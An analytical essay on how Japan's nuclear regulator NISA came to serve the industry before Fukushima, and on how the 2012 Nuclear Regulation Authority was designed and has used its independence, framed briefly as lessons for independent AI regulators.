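# Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority and the design of independent AI regulators

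## How Japan's nuclear regulator came to serve the industry

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (the Authority) is the five-member commission that has overseen nuclear safety in Japan since 19 September 2012. It replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had done that job since 2001 from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament, the Diet, abolished NISA after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. By then, ten investigators appointed by the Diet had concluded that NISA served the companies it was supposed to police. Anyone who wants an independent AI regulator faces a similar problem, because AI developers also know more about their product than the officials who would oversee them.

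### The accident and the two regulators

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that remove the heat need electricity. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency diesel generators, the switchgear and the seawater pumps. Only one generator, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, still worked. The cores of Units 1 to 3 overheated and melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. These figures come from *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書* (2012), the report of the Diet's ten-member Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (the Diet commission).

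Two public bodies were supposed to make the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), guard against such an event. NISA licensed and inspected the plants. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a panel of experts under the Cabinet Office, wrote the guidelines for safety reviews and checked NISA's licensing reviews. This "double check" could catch a mistake only if the two bodies were unlikely to make the same one.

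Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. It can happen without bribery. It may be enough that officials depend on the industry for information, share its worries and hear from it every week, but rarely hear from the public. The Diet commission used the term for Japan's case, saying that the regulator and the regulated had changed places and that the supervision of nuclear safety had collapsed as a result.

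### How the Diet commission worked

This was the first independent inquiry of its kind set up by a Japanese parliament. On 8 December 2011, the presiding officers of the two houses appointed the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, and nine other members. *A manmade accident*, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, lists the ten as two doctors, two scientists, two lawyers, a diplomat, a local resident, a businessperson and a journalist. In about six months, they and their staff interviewed 1,167 people for a total of more than 900 hours and made over 2,000 requests for documents. They also surveyed 2,415 people who had been working at the plant on the day of the accident, as well as evacuees, 10,633 of whom replied. All 19 of the commission's meetings were open to the public. The commission did not consider Japan's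 future energy policy or whether any particular plant should restart.

The Diet commission had a legal right to demand documents, which it used for 13 items. It could also ask the Diet to use parliament's investigative powers against anyone who refused to cooperate, but it never did because every witness it wanted came. According to the English summary, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, NISA left several requests for documents about long power failures unanswered until the commission invoked its legal right.

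### The operators knew more

In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission took the position that nobody needed to plan for a long station blackout (the loss of all alternating current at a plant), because a blackout was improbable and the plants could withstand one well enough. The Diet commission found that the Safety Commission had got the operators to write the justification for this position, which was still in force in March 2011.

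The Diet commission's English summary attributes this episode to NISA, which did not exist in 1993. The Japanese text names the Safety Commission, and the summary's front matter gives the Japanese version precedence wherever the two differ. The correction matters because the Safety Commission was the second check, and a second checker that lets the industry write its reasoning leaves at most one working check.

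Regulators seem to have given way to the operators mostly because the operators understood the plants better. The Diet commission listed inferior expertise first among the reasons, and the handling of the tsunami danger supports this. NISA's standard method for estimating wave heights came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The power industry was deeply involved in developing the method, outsiders could not follow the process, and NISA adopted the result without examining it closely.

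By 2006 NISA and TEPCO both knew, partly from joint study sessions, that a tsunami above the society's estimate would disable the seawater pumps and could lead to core damage, and that one above the level of the plant's grounds would take out all power. They also knew that they had no basis for calling such a tsunami sufficiently unlikely. NISA could see that TEPCO was putting off a response but gave no clear order. It reviewed the tsunami assumptions in private, passed on instructions by word of mouth and kept no records. TEPCO justified doing nothing by citing a low estimated frequency of large tsunamis, but it declined to carry out a full probabilistic assessment, saying the technique was too uncertain. It is hard to hold both positions honestly, and a regulator with strong tsunami specialists of its own might have pointed that out.

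The operators also controlled much of what NISA could see. TEPCO's *当社原子力発電所の点検・補修作業に係るGE社指摘事項に関する調査報告書* (2002), a report submitted to NISA that September, covers 29 cases of inspection and repair work at its nuclear plants. TEPCO admitted that in some of these cases staff had hidden facts or altered records over long periods. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* reports that four companies admitted in 2002 to concealing evidence of cracks from NISA, and that seven of twelve utilities admitted in 2007 to having falsified safety records. Strictly speaking, this is deception rather than capture, but a regulator that relies on operators' records to learn about cracks is poorly placed to challenge those operators.

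### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

NISA belonged to the industry ministry, which supervised the electricity business and made nuclear policy. A NISA official who ordered expensive work was therefore hindering a policy of their own ministry. TEPCO had a long and close relationship with the ministry, of which its dealings with NISA were one small part, and the Diet commission regarded that relationship as the source of the company's leverage. The utilities mostly lobbied together through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

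A dispute over emergency planning shows the conflict most clearly. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its guidelines to match international standards for protecting residents in an accident. NISA objected because its officials thought stricter planning would make people near the plants more anxious, and they worried that this would damage a national programme to burn plutonium-bearing fuel in ordinary reactors. The Safety Commission could not convince them that the change would help protect residents, and it in effect dropped the international standards. A new attempt had just begun when the accident happened in March 2011. The evacuation was chaotic. The zone grew from 3 to 10 to 20 kilometres by the following day, some families moved several times, and some of them moved into areas with higher radiation.

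This time the second checker had seen the problem, but it lost the argument to NISA, which was weighing residents' safety against a fuel programme. The pressure on NISA came from the ministry's own policy, so a rule barring utility lobbyists from its offices would not have changed the outcome.

### Rotation and retirement jobs

NISA's staff were ministry officials, who might spend a few years at the agency before returning to jobs promoting energy projects. Retiring officials could hope for posts in the industries they had dealt with, a practice so common in Japan that it has its own name, *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture*, which summarises a study by the US National Academies, lists a revolving door between industry and regulatory jobs among the features that marked NISA as a captured agency.

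Officials had an obvious reason to go easy on a future employer, but it is hard to prove that they did. Nobody records such a motive, and the best-documented decisions of the period can be explained without it. The Diet commission took the problem seriously enough to ask that staff of any new regulator be barred, without exception, from returning to the ministries that promoted nuclear power. Rotation may have done more harm by limiting expertise, since it takes longer than a normal posting to become a specialist in tsunami hazards or severe accidents.

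### What a new rule would have said about old plants

The last channel most affected the state of the plant in 2011. If a regulator introduced a safety requirement that existing plants did not meet, local residents suing over those plants could cite it as proof that they were right, even though the state had licensed the plants and defended them in court as safe. A judge might then stop a reactor, which would lose the operator revenue and embarrass the regulator. According to the Diet commission, regulators and operators therefore started from the premise that existing plants were already safe and looked for wording that would keep them running. They could accept a new standard if existing plants already met it or if it set no deadline for compliance.

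A severe accident is one that goes beyond what a plant's designers allowed for and damages the core. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators in other countries began to require preparations for such accidents. In Japan, some officials objected that a requirement would amount to admitting that the current rules were defective, and would contradict what the state had told the courts. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission left the preparations to the operators' technical judgement, outside regulation. Because the preparations were voluntary, the backup equipment did not have to meet the reliability standards of the normal safety systems, so it could fail before the systems it was supposed to replace. When regulators moved towards a binding rule around 2010, the utilities sought one that would not cause them trouble in lawsuits or force changes to existing reactors that would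 cut operating time. Both aims recur in their negotiating papers.

The seismic checks followed the same pattern. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had allowed for a peak ground acceleration of only 265 gal, roughly a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told all operators to re-examine their plants against them. TEPCO's interim report on Unit 5, in March 2008, used a design motion of 600 gal. NISA accepted the report, although TEPCO had confirmed the strength of only the reactor building and seven of the unit's many pieces of equipment. The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO internally postponed it to January 2016. TEPCO knew from its own calculations that the plant needed a lot of reinforcement, but by March 2011 it had done none on Units 1 to 3. NISA also knew that the work was urgent, but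 it treated the checks as voluntary and allowed the delay. The delay also postponed the final stage of the checks, which would have covered tsunamis larger than the design allowed for.

The Diet commission found that when new research suggested that a bigger tsunami was possible, TEPCO's managers saw a greater threat to the business, through shutdowns, costs and lost lawsuits, rather than a greater chance of harm to the people living nearby.

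### How much capture explains

The Diet commission concluded that the accident was "manmade". It found that successive regulators and TEPCO managements had many chances to act, but each time they deliberately put off acting, did nothing or decided in favour of their own organisation.

The government had also set up its own inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. Its ten members, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, interviewed 772 people for about 1,479 hours, so the effort was no smaller. But the prime minister had nominated the members, officials on loan from the ministries made up much of the secretariat, and the interviews were voluntary. The members' final list of issues also differs in emphasis, with problems closer to failures of imagination than to capture. It includes effective accident prevention, the failure to consider several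 disasters at once, and the need to look for weaknesses from the victims' standpoint.

*Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares these two reports with TEPCO's own and a private foundation's. The people behind each inquiry had suspected the others of bias. The article finds some bias but, more importantly, finds that all four reports agree on the fundamental problems. This makes it unlikely that the Diet's investigators invented the failings they described. The agreement is weaker evidence that those failings amounted to "capture", because someone could accept every fact about the unfinished checks and still blame ignorance.

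NISA knew in 2006 what a wave higher than the plant's grounds would do, and it knew that TEPCO was stalling, so simple ignorance does not explain the tsunami case. It does not explain the seismic reinforcement case either. Both are clear cases of capture, because officials had the information but held back from using it, and their inaction suited the operator.

Industry influence does not explain some of NISA's other failures well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to keep equipment and train staff for a total loss of power, in a measure known as B.5.b. NISA learned of the measure but never told the utilities. The Diet commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the parts that were not secret and required the operators to act on them. The industry probably did not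 lobby against a measure it had not heard of, so secrecy and a lack of curiosity are likelier explanations. After the 2007 earthquake off Niigata, NISA tried to start planning for combined disasters, even though it doubted that an earthquake and a nuclear accident would coincide. Other government bodies and some of the towns that hosted plants resisted because of the burden, and NISA did not overcome their resistance.

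Some of the complacency was also probably sincere. Calculations in the early 1990s put the risk of a severe accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, one hundredth of the international target for existing plants. Japan's preparations covered only faults that began inside a plant, such as operator error or broken equipment, and left out earthquakes and floods. Later, when the Nuclear Safety Commission discussed a blackout at a plant in Taiwan, a NISA official assured the members that Japanese reactors could withstand a blackout for five to eight hours and that power cuts on Japanese transmission lines usually ended within about thirty minutes. That was true of ordinary power cuts, and nobody pursued the point.

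It is also unclear whether an uncaptured regulator would have made any difference. On 17 June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to the evacuees. The court reasoned that the accident would probably still have happened even if the government had acted on an official long-term assessment of earthquakes off the coast, because the real tsunami was much larger than the one the assessment implied. *福島第一原発事故における組織責任の考え方について* (2022), a law article, is largely a criticism of this judgment. The court's reasoning gives some reason to doubt that a higher sea wall would have saved the plant, but it applies much less to the other omissions. Portable generators, sealed switchgear rooms and crews who had practised working in the dark would have helped whatever the height of the wave, and Japan had left preparations of this kind to the operators' discretion.

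So capture explains the delays over known dangers at existing plants well, but it only partly explains why other dangers went unexamined. There, the style of regulation may have mattered as much. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a follow-up inquiry ten years on, borrows a distinction from an interview with Tsuyoshi Shiina. In "homework style" regulation, the authority sets tasks, the operator completes them, and a pass counts as safe. Even an entirely honest regulator could miss a danger this way by setting the wrong tasks. In the "objective-driven" style, the authority sets a goal, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and the operator has to find a way to meet it.

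### The argument from culture

In his foreword to the Diet commission's English summary, Kurokawa explained the disaster more broadly, calling it "Made in Japan" and tracing it to habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. He wrote that if other Japanese had been in the same positions, "the result may well have been the same." In *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?*, written at the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute two years after the accident, Kitamura called the "Made in Japan" label apt.

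The objection to Kurokawa's cultural explanation is that it excuses the people responsible. If anyone in the post would have done the same, then no particular person decided to leave Units 1 to 3 without reinforcement, and little can be done about it. The commission's own evidence also weakens his explanation. The members of the Nuclear Safety Commission who wanted international emergency standards in 2006 were Japanese, and so were the earthquake researchers whose assessment TEPCO tried to influence, but they held different jobs with different incentives. Lax nuclear regulation is also not unique to Japan. Brookings found some in the United States, though it attributed the problem there more to weak enforcement than to ignored warnings or deception by companies.

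*Lessons From Fukushima* describes the foreword for Japanese readers as vaguer, with no direct mention of culture, and leaves the chairman's message out of its comparison because that message did not necessarily reflect the views of all the members. The Japanese text refers to a "mindset" of the Japanese but ties this to institutions: nearly fifty years of one-party rule, and careers in which people joined a ministry or company after university, rose by seniority and stayed for life. Under those conditions, loyalty to the organisation makes sense.

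The body of the Diet commission's report also avoids blaming individuals, but with a better argument, that treating the disaster as the error of particular people would leave its causes in place. The commission argued that new staff or a new name for the agency would not prevent another disaster. It asked for more thorough reform of the regulator, including independence from the ministries that promoted nuclear power, from the operators and from politicians. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, and by September 2022 lower courts had ruled in a criminal case against former TEPCO executives and in a suit by the company's shareholders.

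## How the 2012 law made the regulator independent

The Diet commission's call for thorough reform came too late to shape the law that set up the new regulator. The upper house passed the law on 20 June 2012, the commission delivered its report on 5 July, and the Authority opened on 19 September. The commission's hearings may still have influenced some legislators, since it had met in public for months.

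*原子力規制委員会の設置をめぐる議論を振り返る*, a paper by Toru Ogino on the Authority's website, traces the outline of the reform to 5 August 2011, when the minister responsible for the aftermath of the accident published a draft plan. This was four months before the Diet commission got its members. The draft proposed taking nuclear licensing away from the industry and education ministries and abolishing the Nuclear Safety Commission together with its double check. On 15 August 2011 the cabinet decided to put the new body under the Environment Ministry. The government, led by the Democratic Party of Japan, submitted its bill on 31 January 2012, and two opposition parties, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and Komeito, submitted a rival bill on 20 April. On 15 June a lower-house committee adopted a new text in place of both, and it became law five days later.

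### What the Diet commission asked for

The commission's recommendations are still a good standard for judging the law. The commission demanded that the regulator's chain of command, powers and procedures be independent of politicians, plant operators and the ministries that promoted nuclear power.

A 2026 report to the Diet from 内閣府 (the Cabinet Office) lists the commission's more specific demands, each with the government's response. The commission wanted the regulator to disclose how it reaches decisions, exclude the electricity companies from the process, and keep minutes of its dealings with operators, politicians and the ministries promoting nuclear power. A third party should draw up a long list of candidates for commissioner, and the Diet should make the final choice. Staff should reach an international standard, foreign experts should advise on how to run the organisation, and a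 no-return rule should apply "from the start" and "without exception". One body should take over the scattered functions, and the Diet should monitor whether it keeps reforming itself. The commission also wanted new safety standards to apply to existing plants as a rule, a practice known as backfitting.

### One head or five commissioners

The government had proposed an agency under a single head because it worried most about the next emergency. One person can decide quickly and coordinate with other ministries, while a committee has to meet first. The opposition cared more about keeping politicians away from safety decisions, and it won a commission that decides by vote.

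The term "Article 3 commission" comes from the National Government Organization Act. Article 3 covers ministries, agencies and commissions, and Article 8 covers councils that deliberate and advise. An Article 3 commission decides in its own name and takes no orders from the ministry above it. Japanese politicians have argued about the two forms so often that the dispute has a nickname, "three-eight". Governing parties tend to prefer a council because it leaves decisions with the minister, and opposition parties tend to prefer a commission. After a series of securities scandals, for example, some people wanted an independent securities commission, but in 1992 the government created an Article 8 body inside the Finance Ministry. In 2012, however, neither side wanted a merely advisory regulator, since the government's proposed agency would also have come under Article 3. They disagreed about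 whether one official or five commissioners should hold the power.

Ogino describes a trade-off that the political scientist Masatsugu Ito took from American research. Officials may bend policy towards interests that the government does not share, which is the "agency cost". A government can limit this by prescribing their procedures tightly and keeping a say in appointments. But the next government inherits the same controls and can use them to reverse the policy, which is the "commitment cost". Courts are hard for any government to steer, so they have a high agency cost and a low commitment cost. An agency with a single head under the executive has a low agency cost and a high commitment cost, and an independent commission falls in between.

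This explains well why a government would choose a commission, but it fits the events of 2012 badly. The Democrats, who lost power that December, had good reason to limit their successors' control over the regulator, yet they had proposed the form that is easier to control. The LDP, which was about to win, had insisted on the more independent form. Yuichi Murakami, in *信頼に値する規制の独立性と透明性* (2023), cites a rival explanation by Koichi Kawai, who found that Japanese governing parties design agencies mostly to get the opposition's agreement without giving up much politically. That seems closer to what happened, since the Democrats had no majority in the upper house and needed a regulator soon.

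An independent commission can also be captured by the industry it regulates. Ogino mentions an old American criticism that such commissions are especially prone to capture because they lack steady political support from the executive and deal with only a few industries, which narrows their view. Distance from the cabinet could therefore leave a regulator more exposed to the companies' influence, depending on who its commissioners and staff are and how openly they work.

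### Who decides in an emergency

The Diet addressed the government's worry about speed by allowing exceptions to the commission's usual decision rules. Normally the chairman and at least two other commissioners must attend a meeting, a majority decides, and the chairman breaks a tie. If a nuclear emergency leaves no time to convene the commission, or too few members can attend, the chairman can act for it on specified matters, including recognising the emergency and proposing instructions to the prime minister.

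The Diet also provided for an emergency in which the chairman and the deputy are both missing. The prime minister normally needs the consent of both houses to appoint a chairman. In such an emergency, the prime minister can appoint one without that consent if the houses fail to vote within ten days of an urgent request and neither house has already refused.

Another exception protects the Authority from the prime minister, who leads the emergency headquarters and can give instructions to ministries, local governments and the operator. These instructions cannot cover judgements the Authority has to make on purely technical and expert grounds to keep a nuclear facility safe. The prime minister can therefore order an evacuation or find fuel for generators, but cannot overrule the Authority on, for example, whether to vent a reactor. The line will not always be that clear, since venting a reactor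 affects the people who live downwind. The Authority's chairman is also a deputy head of the headquarters, so the chairman and the prime minister can coordinate such decisions there.

### Choosing and removing commissioners

The prime minister appoints the chairman and the four other commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet. They serve five-year terms, and the prime minister can remove them only on grounds such as incapacity or misconduct. These rules probably matter more to the regulator's independence than the number of commissioners. Murakami cites a statistical study of Japanese administrative bodies by Shun Ikeda, who found that the power to appoint and dismiss members contributed most to a body's independence and that the number of members made little difference.

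The law falls short of the Diet commission's criteria for appointments. No third party draws up a list of candidates, so the Diet can only accept or reject the prime minister's candidates. Yurman (2012) reported in *Japan launches nuclear safety agency* that the Authority opened without the Diet's consent to its first five members. The first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had been vice-chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, and the other four members were a diplomat, a seismologist, a specialist in nuclear medicine and a manager from a nuclear research institute.

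The law bars officers and employees of nuclear operators from serving as commissioners. It also requires commissioners to have expertise in nuclear safety, which Ogino points out is unusual. The commission that oversees the police limits how many of its members may belong to one party, but the Authority has no such limit because the legislators cared more about knowledge than party balance. But many of the people who understand reactors have worked in the nuclear field. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Profile of Commissioners* (2025) shows that Shinya Nagasaki, a commissioner since 2024, joined Shikoku Electric Power in 1989 and left for a university post in January 1991. Such a short job so long ago is weak evidence of bias, but the disqualification would also have allowed a commissioner with a much longer career at a utility, as long as that career had ended.

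Governments can also influence a regulator through appointments without breaking any rule. In a study that Murakami summarises, Junsuke Matsuura found that under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, who favoured restarting reactors, commissioners close to the operators and officials from the old industry ministry filled the top posts. Matsuura did not find that the government's wishes affected the safety reviews.

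### The ministry, the budget and the public record

The Authority is an external bureau of the Environment Ministry, which has no mandate to promote nuclear power. A 2015 government review found little reason to move it to the Cabinet Office for the sake of independence.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's budget is less protected than its decisions. Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), no body that promotes nuclear technology should set or approve a regulator's budget. Separating the regulator from the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power, dealt with the most obvious danger, but Japan gives some other bodies stronger budget protection. If the cabinet changes the spending request of the National Personnel Authority, which oversees the civil service, it must account for the change to the Diet. Murakami, who had earlier raised the possibility of giving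 the nuclear regulator a similar position directly under the cabinet, warns that governments that want more control over independent bodies often seek it through those bodies' budgets. Yurman cited a reported figure of about $600 million for the nuclear regulator's first annual budget.

The Authority went furthest on openness, largely through its own rules. A September 2012 policy opened its meetings and those of its study teams to the public as a general principle. Staff publish a summary, a list of attendees and the documents whenever three or more commissioners discuss regulation, or when a commissioner or official meets a regulated company. At least two people from the Authority attend each company meeting, and since April 2019 the Authority has also posted automatic transcripts of these meetings. This is a large change from NISA's unrecorded private reviews, but a future commission could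 weaken the policy without a vote in the Diet.

The law requires the Authority to report on its work to the Diet every year, through the prime minister. The Diet commission had asked instead for regular reports on every decision-making process and the people involved. The Authority's commissioners met 67 times in fiscal 2025, according to that year's annual report, and the records of their meetings show more about how they reach decisions than the annual report does.

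Ogino adds that separating the commissioners from the Secretariat makes decisions easier to follow. In a ministry, every decision is formally the minister's, whatever officials argued beforehand. At the Authority, the Secretariat's staff make proposals and the commissioners question them on a live internet broadcast.

### One regulator and new standards for old plants

The Authority took over reactor safety and nuclear security in September 2012. In April 2013 the education ministry transferred to it radiation monitoring, the control of radioisotopes and safeguards (the checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons). In March 2014 it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a separate public body. This consolidation meets the Diet commission's demand for a single organisation, but it leaves no second Japanese body to review the regulator's licensing work. The old double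 check had failed, so the loss may be small, but it makes public scrutiny and foreign reviewers more important.

The law also changed the Reactor Regulation Act so that plants with existing licences must meet new requirements, as OECD NEA's *Regulatory and Institutional Framework for Nuclear Activities* (2024) explains. The new standards for power reactors took effect in July 2013 and require measures against severe accidents.

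Backfitting could make regulators more reluctant to write new standards, because each one may force companies to spend heavily or close a plant. The Diet commission saw this danger and asked for a clear line between plants that must close and plants that may use a second-best measure. In response, the Cabinet Office cites the change in the law and the procedures for reviewing applications, but neither provides such a line. The Authority therefore has to settle much of this through deadlines and individual rulings, which operators have a strong incentive to dispute.

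### The no-return rule

Most of the Authority's first 400 to 500 staff came from NISA, according to Yurman. The no-return rule was supposed to change their incentives, because an official who can never go back to the industry ministry has less reason to please it.

The government's bill applied the rule only to senior officials. The LDP, Komeito and the Communist Party demanded that it cover everyone, and the Democrats gave way, according to an editorial in *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper. The rule is in the supplementary provisions of the law that set up the Authority.

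In practice, the rule against staff moving to parts of government that promote nuclear power is looser than the "without exception" version the Diet commission wanted. There was an exemption for the first five years. In September 2015 the Authority adopted a policy that defined which parts of government count as promoting nuclear power. According to Murakami, senior officials cannot move directly to the industry or education ministry, but ordinary staff can if they avoid the sections closely involved with nuclear power. After a "considerable period" in some other ministry, staff of any rank can move to any section of either. The Cabinet Office describes a stricter rule, under which ministries should respect the purpose of the law and not use another post as a stepping stone to a section that promotes nuclear power. How far these two accounts differ depends on how long a "considerable period"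 is.

The rule also does not prevent industry ministry officials from joining the Authority with their old loyalties, because it only stops the Authority's officials from leaving for the ministry.

Murakami thinks the rule has left the Authority with fewer people to draw on and made it harder to maintain its expertise, because specialists in other ministries are less willing to come if they may not be able to go back. This is a serious objection, given how much NISA had depended on the operators' knowledge. On the other hand, staff who cannot rotate out have more time to become specialists. The Authority opened a training centre in 2014 and later introduced qualifications in five fields, including inspection and safety review. It is short of staff, but not obviously in crisis. On 1 January 2026 it had 1,083 staff and had filled 94.6 per cent of its posts, leaving about 60 vacant.

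### The dispute of 2026

From 26 January to 6 February 2026, a team of eighteen experts from seventeen countries and five IAEA staff reviewed Japan's nuclear regulation. According to the Authority's March 2026 summary of the initial findings, the team praised its leadership and transparent decisions. The team advised it to use a multi-year personnel strategy to keep the expertise it needs for independent decisions, and said the government could help by allowing more staff mobility and more flexible recruitment. The IAEA sent its final report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

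On 8 June the LDP, now the governing party, cited this advice in a proposal to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to relax the no-return rule. According to *Akahata*, the LDP insisted in the same document that enforcing safety rules must not stop reactors from running. *Akahata* also cites a 14 June report in *Asahi Shimbun* that the government had begun to study a change in the law. *Akahata* is a party to the dispute, and it attributes the demand for mobility to the nuclear industry. But its account of 2012 is awkward for the LDP, which at the time joined the Communists in insisting that the rule cover all staff.

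The Authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, who has to fill the vacancies, told an upper-house committee on 17 June that a change would raise concerns about the Authority's independence and needed careful study, even though the IAEA had recommended it. He was answering a question from a Communist member.

On 2 July another party, Nippon Ishin, asked the industry minister for a review of the re-employment restrictions, which it said had limited recruitment. It presented this as a way to shorten safety reviews. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, reports that the proposal would keep restrictions on senior officials. That would bring the rule close to the version in the government's 2012 bill.

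There is a reasonable case for relaxing the rule somewhat. Junior inspectors do not decide whether a reactor restarts, and a career with no way out may put off good candidates. But if ordinary staff can already move to most of the industry ministry, as Murakami describes, relaxing the rule for them would mainly allow moves to the sections closely involved with nuclear power, which the rule is meant to prevent. The government could also increase mobility through universities, foreign regulators and ministries with no interest in nuclear power, and it could make recruitment more flexible without changing the rule.

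The Authority has meanwhile worked to reduce its staff shortage. In fiscal 2025 it hired 32 new recruits and 23 people with experience in companies and elsewhere. In early September 2026 it adopted a personnel strategy, which includes recruitment, to deal with the ageing of its technical staff (JAIF, 2026).

### Staff on loan from industry

The Authority also fills gaps with people on loan from private companies, to which they are expected to return. The anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) examined the Cabinet Secretariat's data on them in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026). CNIC reports a significant increase since 2012, though it concedes that they are not a particularly high share of the staff, which it puts at 1,064 in 2025. Their positions matter more than their number, because CNIC found people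 from regulated companies and their subcontractors in the licensing departments and regional offices as well as in research.

Government rules forbid these employees to work on matters related to their own company or to hold a post in which they might grant it a licence. This prevents the most direct conflict of interest but does much less about interests that the companies share. An engineer on loan from one utility could help all of them by being lenient when reviewing another company's application or drafting a general rule. CNIC does not show that anyone has done so.

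Staff on loan can bring knowledge the Authority would struggle to find elsewhere. Commissioner Tomoyuki Sugiyama first came on loan from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a public research body, and worked on reviews of power reactors against the new severe-accident requirements. But it is odd to restrict officials' moves to the industry ministry while letting company employees work in the licensing departments and then return to the industry. If the worry is that people go easy on a future employer, it applies at least as strongly to someone whose return is already arranged.

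## How the Authority has used its independence

The Authority's decisions are a better guide to its independence than the wording of its law. NISA looked for ways to keep existing reactors running, whereas the Authority has kept many of them shut for years and refused to let one restart. But it has also eased two rules that hindered the industry, and for about ten years it failed to notice that a utility was rigging its earthquake data.

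### How a restart review works

A company that wants to restart a reactor under the 2013 standards needs three approvals, as Matsuura explains in *原子力規制委員会の独立性を検証する* (2020). The main one is a change to the reactor's installation permit, for which the Authority examines the basic design and the earthquakes and tsunamis the plant must withstand. Another covers the detailed design and construction plan, and the third covers the operating rules. The three reviews run in parallel, mostly in meetings that anyone can watch online, although meetings on terrorism are closed. Companies also seek the agreement of the prefecture and the host town, which can take years.

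By July 2025 the Authority had granted the main permit to 18 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that 15 had restarted by September 2026 and 17 others were at some stage of the process. Not all of the 15 run at once. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites the Authority's count of 11 in operation, out of 54 before the accident. Another 20 were offline, and owners were decommissioning the rest.

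The Authority's reviews are slow. Among the 16 reactors that had the main permit by spring 2020, Matsuura found an average wait of 1,030 days, ranging from 400 days for Takahama 1 and 2 to 2,252 for Onagawa 2. This average understates the wait because it leaves out reactors still under review. The operator of the three Tomari reactors applied in July 2013, and the Authority did not approve the first of them until July 2025. The Authority can evidently work faster when it faces a deadline, since Takahama 1 and 2 would have had to close permanently if it had not finished by July 2016.

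### Refusing and stopping reactors

On 13 November 2024 the Authority refused to approve the Tsuruga 2 reactor. This was its first refusal under the 2013 standards, which forbid important reactor buildings above a fault that could move. The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, had applied nine years earlier. It argued that a fault near the reactor was inactive and did not run under the building, but the Authority found that the company had not shown either. The Authority had already interrupted the review twice over faulty documents, including drill-core descriptions that the company had rewritten. The company wanted time for more surveys and said after the refusal that it would apply again.

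NISA had let TEPCO put off its tsunami defences even though neither had grounds for calling a large tsunami unlikely. At Tsuruga, the Authority counted a similar uncertainty against the operator and refused its application. That is the Authority's only refusal in over a decade, but the number of refusals may be a poor measure of its strictness, which mostly causes delay because a company can keep revising its application until it passes.

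The Authority has also stopped reactors that had already passed its review. Its standards require a backup facility with its own control room and pumps, so operators can keep cooling a reactor after an attack such as a deliberate plane crash. Companies had five years to build it, starting from the approval of each plant's construction plan. In April 2019 they asked for more time, saying the work was larger and harder than expected. The Authority refused, and Sendai 1 and 2, the first reactors to restart under the new standards, had to stop in 2020.

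### The 60-year rule

After the accident, the Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20. The government of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida wanted them to run longer. A law passed in May 2023 kept the nominal limit of 60 years but excluded time a reactor had spent shut down for reasons such as safety reviews and court orders. It also gave the industry minister the decision on extensions. The Authority must now check the condition of each reactor at 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

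The Authority approved its part of the plan on 13 February 2023 by four votes to one. The majority held that how long a reactor may run is a matter of energy policy, on which a safety regulator should not take a position, and that the regulator's job is to check whether an old reactor still meets the standards. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, replied that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not make reactors safer. He also pointed out that the longer the Authority reviewed a reactor, the older the reactor would be when it ran. Sugiyama voted in favour but complained that the commissioners had been working to a deadline set outside the Authority.

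The majority's argument is reasonable, since 40 years was never a physical limit. The way the decision was prepared is harder to defend. Secretariat officials met officials from the industry ministry's energy agency at least seven times between July and September 2022 to discuss the subject, before the commissioners had asked for any work on it. The public learned of these meetings that December, after CNIC obtained an internal document. The Authority later extended its disclosure rules to meetings with ministries that promote nuclear power. The five commissioners did argue and vote in public, but only after their staff had spent months discussing the options with the ministry that the 2012 law was supposed to separate them from.

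### More time for the counter-terrorism facilities

In August 2026 the Authority gave companies the extra time it had refused them in 2019. They now have five years from when a reactor begins operating to complete its anti-terrorism facility. According to RYT9's *ญี่ปุ่นขยายเวลาก่อสร้างศูนย์รับมือก่อการร้าย* (2026), a Thai report based on Kyodo's coverage, Onagawa 2 would have had to stop in December 2026 but can now run without the facility until December 2029. The deadline for Shimane 2 moves from August 2028 to January 2030, and that for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 from September 2029 to April 2031. Ziegler's *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (2026) also reports that the change averts a shutdown.

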